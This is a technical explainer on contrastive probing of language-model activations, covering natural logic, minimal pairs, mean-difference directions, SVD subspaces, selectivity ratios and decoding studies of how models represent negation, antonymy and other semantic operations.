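# Detecting Semantic Operations in Language Model Activations with Contrastive Probing

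## Semantic operations, minimal pairs and a model's internal activations

Contrastive probing is a method for studying what a language model computes between reading a text and answering. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that are identical except for one small edit, records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) each time, and studies the difference between them. The edit usually carries a *semantic operation*, a change of meaning such as negating a sentence or swapping a term for a more general one. Two inputs that differ by one such edit form a *minimal pair*. Researchers want to know whether the difference in activations encodes the operation or only the changed words or the changed answer.

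*Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) opens its study of six semantic operations with the premise "The engineer completed the project" and two sentences that contradict it. "The engineer did not complete the project" does so by negation, and "The engineer abandoned the project" does so with an antonym, a word of opposite meaning. A model that answers "contradiction" both times is correct, but its answers don't show whether it handled the two cases differently. Its training did not directly require it to tell them apart, and it might have learned only to answer "contradiction" when "not" appears.

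Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a system's inputs and outputs provide too little evidence about the mechanism that links them. They cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories testing whether the reader can track another person's false belief. Its performance fell sharply when a second researcher made small conceptual changes to the stories. Its correct answers to the original stories were therefore poor evidence that it could track false beliefs.

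### Three labels, seven relations

The engineer example uses *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true, and contradicts it if no situation makes both true. All other pairs are labelled "neutral". Much of the work on NLI relies on large collections of labelled examples. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes one with 570,000 sentence pairs, which people wrote in a task based on image captions.

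*Natural logic* describes how two sentences relate in finer detail than the three NLI labels do. It derives inferences from the words and syntax of ordinary sentences, without first translating them into a formal language. In MacCartney and Manning's version, presented in *An extended model of natural logic*, every expression stands for a set ("dog" for the set of dogs, a whole sentence for the set of situations that make it true), and exactly one of seven relations holds between any two expressions. The last column of the table below gives the NLI label when the two expressions are a premise and a hypothesis.

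| Relation of x to y | Example | In terms of sets | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | x and y are the same set | entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | x lies inside y | entailment |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | y lies inside x | neutral |
| Exhaustive exclusion | human, nonhuman | no overlap, and nothing falls outside both | contradiction |
| Alternation | cat, dog | no overlap, but some things fall outside both | contradiction |
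| Cover | animal, nonhuman | overlap, and nothing falls outside both | neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | all other cases | neutral |

(MacCartney and Manning's own name for exhaustive exclusion is "negation". The longer name keeps the relation apart from the act of inserting "not".)

The two hypotheses about the engineer are both labelled contradictions, but they make different claims. Inserting "not" produces exhaustive exclusion, since the engineer either completed the project or did not. Antonyms mostly produce alternation, because there is usually a middle case. An engineer who is still at work has neither completed the project nor abandoned it. "Abandoned" therefore entails "did not complete", but not the reverse.

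An edit's effect on the whole sentence also depends on the surrounding words. Dogs are animals, so "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction: "Rex is not an animal" entails "Rex is not a dog". Likewise, "no animals barked" entails "no dogs barked". Logicians call this property of a context *monotonicity*. An upward-monotone context keeps the direction of entailment, and a downward-monotone context such as "not" reverses it. Some words do neither, so "most humans talk" and "most animals talk" don't entail each other. Other words have different effects in different positions. "All" is downward monotone in the noun that follows it, so in an example from *NatLogAttack* (2023), "All the kids run" entails "All the boys run". Two reversals cancel out, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

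MacCartney and Manning turn these observations into a procedure that breaks the route from premise to hypothesis into single edits, finds the relation each edit produces by itself, adjusts that relation for the context, and then combines the results. Their example starts from "Stimpy is a cat". Changing "cat" to "dog" gives alternation. Inserting "not" gives exhaustive exclusion. The two combine into forward entailment, so "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a dog". Changing "dog" to "poodle" would normally give reverse entailment, but "not" flips it to forward entailment here. The premise therefore entails "Stimpy is not a poodle".

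An operation therefore does not determine the label, which is useful for contrastive probing. Replacing "animal" with "dog" gives a neutral hypothesis in a plain sentence and an entailed one under "not". An experimenter can use such contexts to keep the operation constant while the label varies, then check whether the activations follow the operation or the label. Not every dataset follows the calculus, though. Aljaafari and colleagues label a hypothesis neutral when a general term such as "staff" replaces "engineers", but under natural logic it is an entailment.

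### From text to a prediction

Virtually all modern language models are transformers (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The most common kind learns by predicting the next *token* of a text, which is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer does a computation on the vectors it receives and adds the result to each position's vector. After any layer, the vector at a given position is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything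 the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. An *activation* is a vector that the model computes at a particular layer and token position, either the residual stream itself or the output of one of the parts that add to it.

Each layer has two such parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which Elhage and colleagues describe as moving information. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each handles a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The second part is the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that operates on each position separately, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes.

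The word "not" enters the model at its own position inside the hypothesis, while the model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt. Only attention heads can carry information from one position to the other. If two prompts end in the same words, any difference between their activations at the last position must therefore have come through attention (apart from a small shift in position when one sentence is longer). That difference cannot simply be the input vector of "not", but it could still be the word's identity, copied there by a head, with no information about how the word affects the sentence's meaning.

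After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an *unembedding* matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its *logit*. A function named softmax turns the logits $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

To get an NLI judgement, a researcher can put the premise and hypothesis into a prompt and compare the scores of the label words. The *logit difference* is the score of one candidate answer minus the score of another. Taking logarithms of the formula above cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

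$$\log p_i - \log p_j = x_i - x_j.$$

If the logit of "contradiction" exceeds that of "entailment" by 2, the model therefore gives "contradiction" about 7.4 times the probability, whatever the other fifty thousand tokens are doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) adds a geometrical reading. Write $h$ for the final vector and $w_i$ for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $i$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, the logit difference is

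$$x_i - x_j = h \cdot (w_i - w_j).$$

One direction in the residual stream thus determines which of two given answers has the higher logit. Because $h$ is a sum, researchers can split the logit difference into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs.

The *logit lens*, whose standard version is described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. The result is the prediction the model would make if, in the words of *What do your logits know?* (2026), "nothing more is added to the residual stream". Tracking the logit difference from layer to layer shows roughly where one label's logit rises above the other's.

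*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that its output can be hard to interpret because layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer and applies it before decoding. Both lenses convert activations into predictions about words. Information such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation may not favour any particular word, so both lenses could miss it.

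A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope these directions, called features, will match recognisable concepts, as one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet matched the Golden Gate Bridge. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which such features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods at reading out a known property.

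### Present, consistent, used

Suppose a researcher has collected activation differences from several hundred negation pairs and several hundred antonym pairs. Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that information about the operation is *present*, so an observer can tell from the activations which operation took place. The second is that the information has a *consistent* form, so that negating a sentence about an engineer shifts the activations in much the same way as negating a sentence about a train. The third and strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that its answer depends on it.

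The idea of a consistent form goes back to simpler models that gave each word one fixed vector. In the best-known result, which Millière recounts, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word vector is "queen". The step from male to female seemed to be the same whatever the starting word. How widely such regularities hold depends heavily on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that one set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on analogies of this type and under 30% on a larger and more varied benchmark. They conclude that a claim about a linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data, so "negation is a direction" is too vague to test.

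A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to test whether a property is present in them. If it can sort unseen activation differences into negation and antonymy, those differences contain something that separates the two. The probe's success doesn't show what that something is, because a minimal pair changes several things at once. The negation pairs all contain "not", so a probe that detects the word will sort them perfectly. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising word identities. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard check, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and train the probe again. High accuracy on random labels shows that the probe is memorising. But the check suits properties of single words, and Belinkov finds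 it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as negation and entailment.

Even a probe that passes its controls does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe on the activations of an already trained model, without reference to the model's predictions, so the probe's accuracy measures only what the probe can extract. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the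 word.

At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, an activation difference $\Delta$ changes the logit difference between two labels by exactly $\Delta \cdot (w_i - w_j)$. The part of $\Delta$ orthogonal to $w_i - w_j$ has no effect on the choice between those labels, but a probe can still read it. A probe could therefore separate negation from antonymy perfectly using information that plays no role in the model's choice of label. In earlier layers, later heads and MLPs might use that information, but finding out whether they do requires an intervention.

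Information that a probe can decode may have little effect on a model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined relations between general and specific terms in four models and found them linearly decodable in all four, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions behind it only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. Because these are vision models, the result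 is only suggestive for language, but it is a reason not to treat a failed probe as proof that a location does not matter.

To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and check how the output changes. Lee and colleagues require the specific change expected from that feature, which is a demanding standard for semantic operations. A direction that pushes the model towards "contradiction" on any input will flip the label on negation pairs, even though it may encode only the label. Millière and Buckner add a requirement from the philosophy of representation, that the model must be able to misrepresent the feature. If an activation pattern represents negation, the pattern should be able to occur when the sentence contains no negation, and the model should then make the corresponding error.

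Researchers have tested these claims in several ways. Decoding experiments train probes on activation differences, and transfer experiments test whether a direction found on one set of sentences still works on another. The other methods intervene on the model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations during a run. An interchange intervention replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another input. Patching and ablation swap or switch off the outputs of single heads and MLPs to trace how the effect of "not" reaches the answer. Removal experiments erase a piece of information from the activations and measure what the model can no longer do.

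## How activation differences are built and measured

To measure activation differences, a researcher writes a set of minimal pairs, chooses a layer and a token position, matches positions between the two inputs in each pair, and subtracts one activation from the other. The researcher then summarises the differences across all pairs, usually as an average direction or a small subspace.

### Writing the pairs

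Aljaafari and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 300 pairs for each of their six operations. Each pair starts from a premise and a hypothesis that follows from it, such as "The company hired three new engineers last month" and "The company hired new engineers". The model then edited only the hypothesis. For negation it wrote "The company did not hire new engineers", and for antonymy "The company fired new engineers". The prompt told the model to discard any pair that was ungrammatical or implausible, or that changed more than one aspect of the meaning. The researchers then ran a program to confirm that each record had all its fields. They describe no further check of the sentences, so the claim that each edit changes only one aspect of the meaning depends largely on the model's own checking.

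In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built 350 sentence pairs each in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese to study how models translate negation. One English pair is "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". This pair isolates negation better than the one about hiring, because "did not hire" also adds an auxiliary verb and changes the form of the main verb.

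### Choosing a layer and a position

Researchers usually record many layers, since they don't know in advance where a model handles the operation. Aljaafari and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer. Reporting only the best layer overstates the result, because the highest of thirty noisy measurements will exceed a typical one. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer and position on 100 pairs and reporting results on 100 others.

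Token position affects what the difference can contain. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the two runs are identical before the edit and the difference there is exactly zero. Nguyen and colleagues compared activations at the verb and at the last token of the source sentence, usually the full stop, where the activation can reflect the whole sentence. In English the verb comes just after "not", so a difference there may mostly reflect that word. French puts its negation on both sides of the verb ("ne taille pas"), so the verb's activation can reflect "ne" but not "pas".

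Aljaafari and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also scored candidate answers there, for prompts of the form "X that is not Y is Z". A difference at this position is a good candidate for explaining the prediction, but it is also the hardest to separate from a change in the answer. Some studies instead average the activations over all tokens, which removes the need to choose a position. However, the average includes the token "not", so part of the difference comes directly from that word's input vector.

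### Matching positions when the edit adds words

"The engineer completed the project" has five words, and "The engineer did not complete the project" has seven. Subtracting activations by position number would therefore compare "project" with "complete". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They skipped the inserted negation when matching positions, so that "capital" lines up in the two versions of the question.

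Other researchers keep only pairs of equal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of real and invented drug names, required both the names and the full prompts to have the same number of tokens. This and one further filter left 168 sets of prompts. Words in sentences of equal length can still be misaligned, because a longer word early in one sentence may be offset by a shorter word later. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore requires every word boundary to fall at the same token position in both inputs. Negation pairs rarely meet such a rule, because "not" usually adds a token.

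Long prompts with headings can be aligned more loosely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches headings such as TASK and ACTION across prompts and interpolates between them, so that the middle of a section in one prompt corresponds to the middle of the same section in the other. Within a single sentence, this method would often match unrelated words.

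### Subtracting and averaging

Write $h^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation at layer $l$ and the chosen position when the model reads input $x$, and $T_o(x)$ for the same input after operation $o$. The activation difference for pair $i$ is

$$\Delta_o^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l)}(T_o(x_i)) - h^{(l)}(x_i).$$

Averaging over $N$ pairs and scaling the result to length one gives the mean-difference direction:

$$\bar{\delta}_o^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_o^{(l)}(x_i), \qquad v_o^{(l)} = \frac{\bar{\delta}_o^{(l)}}{\lVert \bar{\delta}_o^{(l)} \rVert}.$$

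Some researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues, skip the scaling. The case for averaging assumes that each difference is a shared effect plus noise specific to the pair, which Aljaafari and colleagues write as

$$\Delta_o^{(l)}(x_i) = \delta_o^{(l)} + \varepsilon_i^{(l)}.$$

If the noise averages to zero, a large sample leaves only $\delta_o$. But a side effect that occurs in every pair, such as an extra token, becomes part of $\delta_o$, and collecting more pairs does not remove it.

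The mean is a good summary only if the individual differences point in roughly the same direction. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation differences at layer 22 and the last prompt token had an average cosine of 0.853 with their mean. They included only questions where the model had switched to a suitable new answer, so the figure covers only successful negation. A few coordinates with very large values can distort cosines in Gemma models, so Nguyen and colleagues set those coordinates to zero before comparing directions.

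Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* that the average of paired differences equals the difference between the two group averages, provided every pair has equal weight. Shuffling the partners would therefore leave the mean unchanged. Minimal pairs improve the mean only because they give both groups the same topics and nearly the same words. They matter more for measuring how the differences vary, since shuffled partners would add topic differences to every subtraction.

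Researchers can construct approximate minimal pairs when no exact ones exist. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each activation from one dataset with the most similar activation from another. They did this to separate the components of mean-difference directions, which often mix several concepts of meaning and style. For example, they found that a direction meant to capture unsafe answers also contained components related to refusing requests.

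### Finding a subspace

An operation may not reduce to one direction. Negating "must" may change the activations differently from negating "can". To capture such variation, Aljaafari and colleagues stack the differences of one operation as the rows of a matrix $D_o$, subtract the mean difference from each row (a step known as centring), and apply *singular value decomposition* (SVD):

$$\tilde{D}_o = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

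The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. The first $k$ columns span the operation subspace. If these columns form the rows of a matrix $B_o$, the part of any difference $\delta$ that lies in the subspace is $B_o^{\top} B_o \delta$. Aljaafari and colleagues set $k$ to 4, in models whose activations have between 2,048 and 3,072 dimensions.

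The selectivity ratio compares how strongly an operation's own differences project onto its subspace with how strongly those of the other operations do:

$$\rho_o = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert B_o \Delta \rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of operation } o}{\text{mean of } \lVert B_o \Delta \rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of all other operations}}.$$

The *projection energy* of a difference $\Delta$ is the squared length $\lVert B_o \Delta \rVert^2$. A ratio of 1 means the subspace is no more specific to its own operation than to the others.

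### A worked example

Suppose activations have only three coordinates and each operation has two pairs. The negation differences are $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, -1, 0)$. The antonymy differences are $(2, 0.5, 1)$ and $(2, -0.5, -1)$. Both operations have the mean $(2, 0, 0)$, so their mean-difference directions are the same and can't be used to tell negation from antonymy.

Subtracting the mean from the negation differences leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$. All the remaining variation lies along the second coordinate, which becomes negation's main axis. Each negation difference has a projection energy of $1^2 = 1$ on this axis, and each antonymy difference has $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Negation's selectivity is therefore 4.

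Without centring, the first coordinate becomes the main axis because it equals 2 in every pair. Both operations then have a projection energy of $2^2 = 4$ on that axis, so the selectivity falls to 1.

| Treatment of negation's differences | Main axis | Negation energy | Antonymy energy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | second coordinate | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Not centred | first coordinate | 4 | 4 | 1 |

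The mean is the shift that an operation's pairs share, while the centred subspace covers how individual pairs differ from that shift. High selectivity therefore does not show that an operation has a consistent direction. In the example, one negation pair moves up the second coordinate and the other moves down, so no single step along that axis corresponds to "adding negation". This variation might come from how negation affects different verbs, or merely from differences in topic and wording, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues name as possible sources of extra directions.

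An operation can have a consistent direction even when selectivity is low. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector perfectly, but centring the differences leaves no variation, so the main axis is undefined and the operation has no centred subspace.

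A study should therefore report both summaries and say whether it centred the data. Aljaafari and colleagues say in their main text that one of their steering directions comes from the uncentred matrix, but in their appendix they say it comes from the centred subspace.

The ratio also depends on the relative sizes of the differences. Doubling every difference leaves the ratio unchanged, so it allows fair comparisons between layers whose activations differ in size. But doubling only the negation differences in the example would raise negation's selectivity from 4 to 16 without changing any direction. An operation can therefore look selective just because its edits change the activations more.

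### Absence and opposition

A contrast can compare a property with its absence or with its opposite. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. "This film is wonderful" and "This film is awful" express opposite opinions, while "This film lasts two hours" expresses none. If $\mu_+$, $\mu_-$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for positive, negative and neutral sentences, the two contrasts are

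$$\delta_{\text{opposites}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \delta_{\text{presence}} = \mu_+ - \mu_0.$$

Soft filters keep some directions of an activation more strongly than others. When such filters were fitted to texts about sentiment, politics and depression in five models, those fitted to opposites strengthened the evidence for both ends of a scale more consistently than those fitted to presence and absence.

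The sentences in a negation pair make opposite claims, and only one contains the word "not", so the activation difference could come from the extra word, the reversed meaning or both. An antonym pair reverses the claim, or nearly does, without adding a word like "not". Comparing antonymy with negation therefore helps to separate these explanations.

Antonym pairs have no natural direction. Replacing "hot" with "cold" and replacing "cold" with "hot" are equally good examples of antonymy, but in identical sentences the two edits produce opposite differences. A dataset with equal numbers of both would have a mean difference of zero. Aljaafari and colleagues avoid this cancellation because they always change a hypothesis that the premise entails into one that it contradicts. But the direction then depends on the label, so the shift their antonym pairs share may reflect the change from "entailment"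 to "contradiction" and nothing specific to antonyms.

### What else an edit changes

Even a one-word edit can alter several properties of a sentence. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that a negation marker can change the syntax, that an antonym can be rarer or more formal than the word it replaces, and that a more specific term can bring in extra words. Some operations also change sentence length, although they write that their edits do not do so systematically. The median hypothesis grows from 6 to 8 tokens under negation and from 9 to 11 when a general term replaces a specific one, but stays at 5 under antonymy. A probe that detected only length could therefore separate some of the operations.

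Such side effects can dominate a direction. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examined a contrastive direction intended to make a model's answers less biased. It was almost perpendicular to the direction computed for changing the model's preferences, with an average cosine of −0.016. Adding it at high strength made the model choose "unknown" about 7 percentage points more often and lowered its accuracy on questions with a clear answer from 48.3% to 45.8%. The direction had captured a general tendency to avoid answering. This side effect was smaller in a second model, Llama 3.2 3B.

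For semantic operations, the most troublesome side effect is a change of NLI label. Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, showed how to separate it from negation. They took existing NLI examples in English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese, removed a negation from each, corrected the grammar by hand and relabelled the results. Removing the negation changed the label in some examples but not in others. "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts "My grandpa was the nicest guy you'll ever meet!", but without "not" the pair is neutral. In an example where the label stayed the same, it follows that the rabbis saw the signs whether or not the signs impressed them.

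The researchers discarded sentences that made no sense without the negation, such as one about a deaf friend who "can listen to music". They also used a language model's probabilities to check that the edited sentences were about as natural as the originals. The label changed in 69.4% of the English pairs. Across languages, this share ranged from 53.5% in Chinese to 71.9% in Bulgarian.

Hartmann and colleagues then tested mBERT, an early multilingual model that they had trained further on English NLI. They looked at pairs where the model had labelled the original correctly. When removing the negation turned an English contradiction into a neutral pair, the model gave the right new label only 48.4% of the time. When the pair remained a contradiction, it kept the right label in 85.3% of English cases but only 67.2% of French ones. The model apparently used the negation word as a cue for "contradiction"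 even where the word was irrelevant.

The study measured answers rather than activations, but dividing the pairs in the same way would help show whether activation differences reflect the negation or the label. A researcher should also check the model's own answers, since mBERT often changed its answer when the correct label stayed the same.

Topic is easier to deal with, because both sentences in a minimal pair are about the same thing. It becomes a serious problem when researchers compare separate groups of texts. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the harm by deliberately introducing a topic bias. They sorted examples of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, into five topic groups. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from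 a single group.

For each dataset, a concept's direction was its average activation minus the average over all concepts. This direction was then added to a model's activations, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The topic bias reduced the combined score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The biased direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic.

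To correct this, they keep only the parts of the direction along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of the other concepts do. With this filter, the biased dataset gave a score of 0.543, or 88% of the filtered method's score on balanced data, and the direction's cosine with the topic fell to 0.071. Deleting the known topic direction by hand gave 0.583, so the filter did nearly as well without any information about the topics.

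The filter works because the other concepts' examples also vary in topic. It would not remove a side effect that only the target concept has. For example, if negation is the only operation in a dataset that inserts "not", the filter will keep the word's identity as part of negation.

### Controls

No single comparison can exclude all these alternatives. A sound design needs at least the following controls:

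- Random subspaces show how much an arbitrary projection would capture. Aljaafari and colleagues compare their results with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions. This is a fairly weak test, because they fit the operation subspace to data and the random one to nothing. Fitting a subspace to pairs with shuffled operation names would be stricter, as would measuring selectivity on pairs that played no part in the fitting.
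- Meaningless edits of equal length test for the effect of inserting words. "The company did indeed hire new engineers" has the same auxiliary, verb form and number of words as the version with "not", but it leaves the claim intact. Studies of polarity-aware probing, which test how truth probes respond to negation, use a meaningless marker for a similar purpose.
- Several wordings of one operation help to separate it from a particular word. Yoon and colleagues negate each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". If a direction computed from "not" alone also fits "by no means", it cannot merely encode the identity of "not".
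- Each operation should occur with different labels. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for models that give in too easily to users, recommends building whichever condition the original design left out. For negation, that means adding a premise such as "The engineer abandoned the project". It contradicts "The engineer completed the project" and entails "The engineer did not complete the project", so inserting "not" now moves the label from contradiction to entailment. A difference that encodes only the label should reverse, and one that encodes negation should not. Aljaafari and colleagues ran several checks for label effects but did not fully cross operations with labels.
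- The test sentences should use vocabulary that the researcher held out when computing the direction. Nguyen and colleagues computed theirs from 150 pairs per language and shared no verb or other predicate between those pairs and the ones used for selection and testing. A random split of the pairs is weaker, because the same verbs can appear on both sides. Even their split leaves "not" in every English negation, so it needs to be combined with a change of wording.

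## Evidence from decoding: can the operation be read from the difference?

In the most direct decoding test of semantic operations, Aljaafari and colleagues computed the activation difference for each of their 1,800 minimal pairs and trained a classifier to predict which of six operations had produced it. The classifier was right about 95% of the time, but it is hard to tell whether it detected the operation or something else that varies with it, such as the label, the edited words or the length of the sentence.

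### Telling six operations apart

The table shows the six operations applied to one example. The premise, "The company hired three new engineers last month", entails the original hypothesis, "The company hired new engineers".

| Operation | Change | Edited hypothesis | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | inserts a negation marker | The company did not hire new engineers | contradiction |
| Antonymy | substitutes a word of opposite meaning | The company fired new engineers | contradiction |
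| Quantification | changes the quantifier | The company hired no new engineers | contradiction |
| Abstraction | substitutes a more general term | The company hired new staff | neutral |
| Specification | substitutes a more specific term | The company hired new software engineers | neutral |
| Co-hyponymy | substitutes another member of the same category | The company hired new designers | neutral |

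The researchers also tried swapping a whole for one of its parts, but dropped this operation because the resulting labels were inconsistent. They tested four small open models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, without training them further on NLI. They leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

Aljaafari and colleagues fitted a four-dimensional subspace to each operation's differences, separately for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer. They projected the differences onto these subspaces and trained a linear classifier to identify the operation, using five-fold cross-validation over the pairs. Guessing would give 16.7% accuracy. The next table shows the accuracy at the best layer, counting layers from 0.

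| Model | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B (28 layers) | 94.4% (layer 9) | 93.4% (layer 26) | 96.6% (layer 27) |
| Qwen2.5 3B (36 layers) | 94.9% (layer 12) | 93.4% (layer 12) | 95.9% (layer 1) |
| Phi-3 Mini (32 layers) | 98.9% (layer 31) | 95.6% (layer 12) | 98.7% (layer 12) |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 99.9% (layer 7) | 99.8% (layer 25) | 84.8% (layer 28) |

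Despite these accuracies, the operation subspaces overlap heavily. The selectivity ratio, which is 1 when a subspace responds no more to its own operation than to the others, peaked at 1.16 to 2.07, depending on the model and component. All twelve peaks were higher than random subspaces would explain, and they occurred between 59% and 97% of the way through the network. Higher selectivity did not mean higher accuracy, and the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B had the highest selectivity in the study but the lowest accuracy.

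Selectivity also varied between operations, averaging 2.13 for abstraction, 1.96 for quantification, 1.88 for co-hyponymy, 1.21 for specification and 1.03 for negation. Selectivity for negation and antonymy fell below 1 in several cases, which means that other operations' differences projected more strongly onto their subspaces than their own did. The models may still have a consistent direction for negation, which this test would miss because centring removes the shift that all negation pairs share.

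An operation with weak selectivity can still be easy to decode. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise how two words are related from prompts such as "Consider A and B together". Antonymy was the easiest relation to decode in all three of their models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best layer reached 98% for antonymy, compared with 84% for more specific terms, 75% for more general terms and 74% for synonyms. The training and test pairs had no words in common, so the probe could not rely on memorising which words have opposites. But it read activations from prompts containing both words, so it may have compared them directly, which is not possible with an activation difference between two sentences.

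Aljaafari and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the models begin to favour the label that the edit should produce. In Qwen3 1.7B and Phi-3 Mini, the logit difference stayed near zero until 60% to 70% of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5 3B it rose sharply only in the final quarter. In Gemma 3 4B it rose gradually at first, dipped at 60% to 65% depth, then climbed steeply. The difference peaked at 86% to 94% depth in all four models, and no operation consistently came before the others. Attention contributed most to the final answer in Phi-3 Mini, and the MLPs contributed most in Gemma 3 4B. Results for the two Qwen models were mixed.

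The classifier could therefore identify the operation well before the logit lens showed any preference for a label. In Gemma 3 4B it was 99.9% accurate at layer 7, about a fifth of the way through the model's layers. Information available that early could well come from the words of the sentence, and is unlikely to come from the model's finished answer.

### Operation or label?

In this dataset, negation, antonymy and quantification always turn an entailment into a contradiction, and the other three operations always turn it into a neutral pair. A direction that separates contradictions from neutral pairs would therefore look partly specific to each operation. But the label alone cannot explain the six-way accuracy, because each label covers three operations, and a classifier using only the correct label would be right a third of the time.

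Aljaafari and colleagues ran four checks for label effects. In the most direct one, they trained classifiers to distinguish operations that share a label, so the label could not help. Accuracy averaged 53.9% among the three contradiction operations and 65.5% among the three neutral ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The activation differences therefore contain information about the operation beyond its label.

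These figures are hard to reconcile with the six-way results, and the paper does not explain why they differ. Sorting differences into three operations is easier than sorting them into six, because a six-way classifier can do it by ignoring three of its options. The lowest six-way accuracy in the study was 84.8%, so the same information should allow an average of at least 84.8% across the two label groups. But the best result for any model and component was 68.7% among contradictions and 78.0% among neutral pairs. A classifier that identified the label perfectly and then sorted operations within each label at the reported average rates would score about 60% on the six-way task, compared with the roughly 95% reported. The two analyses may have used different layers or projections. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the lower figures are the safer estimate of how much information the differences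 contain beyond the label.

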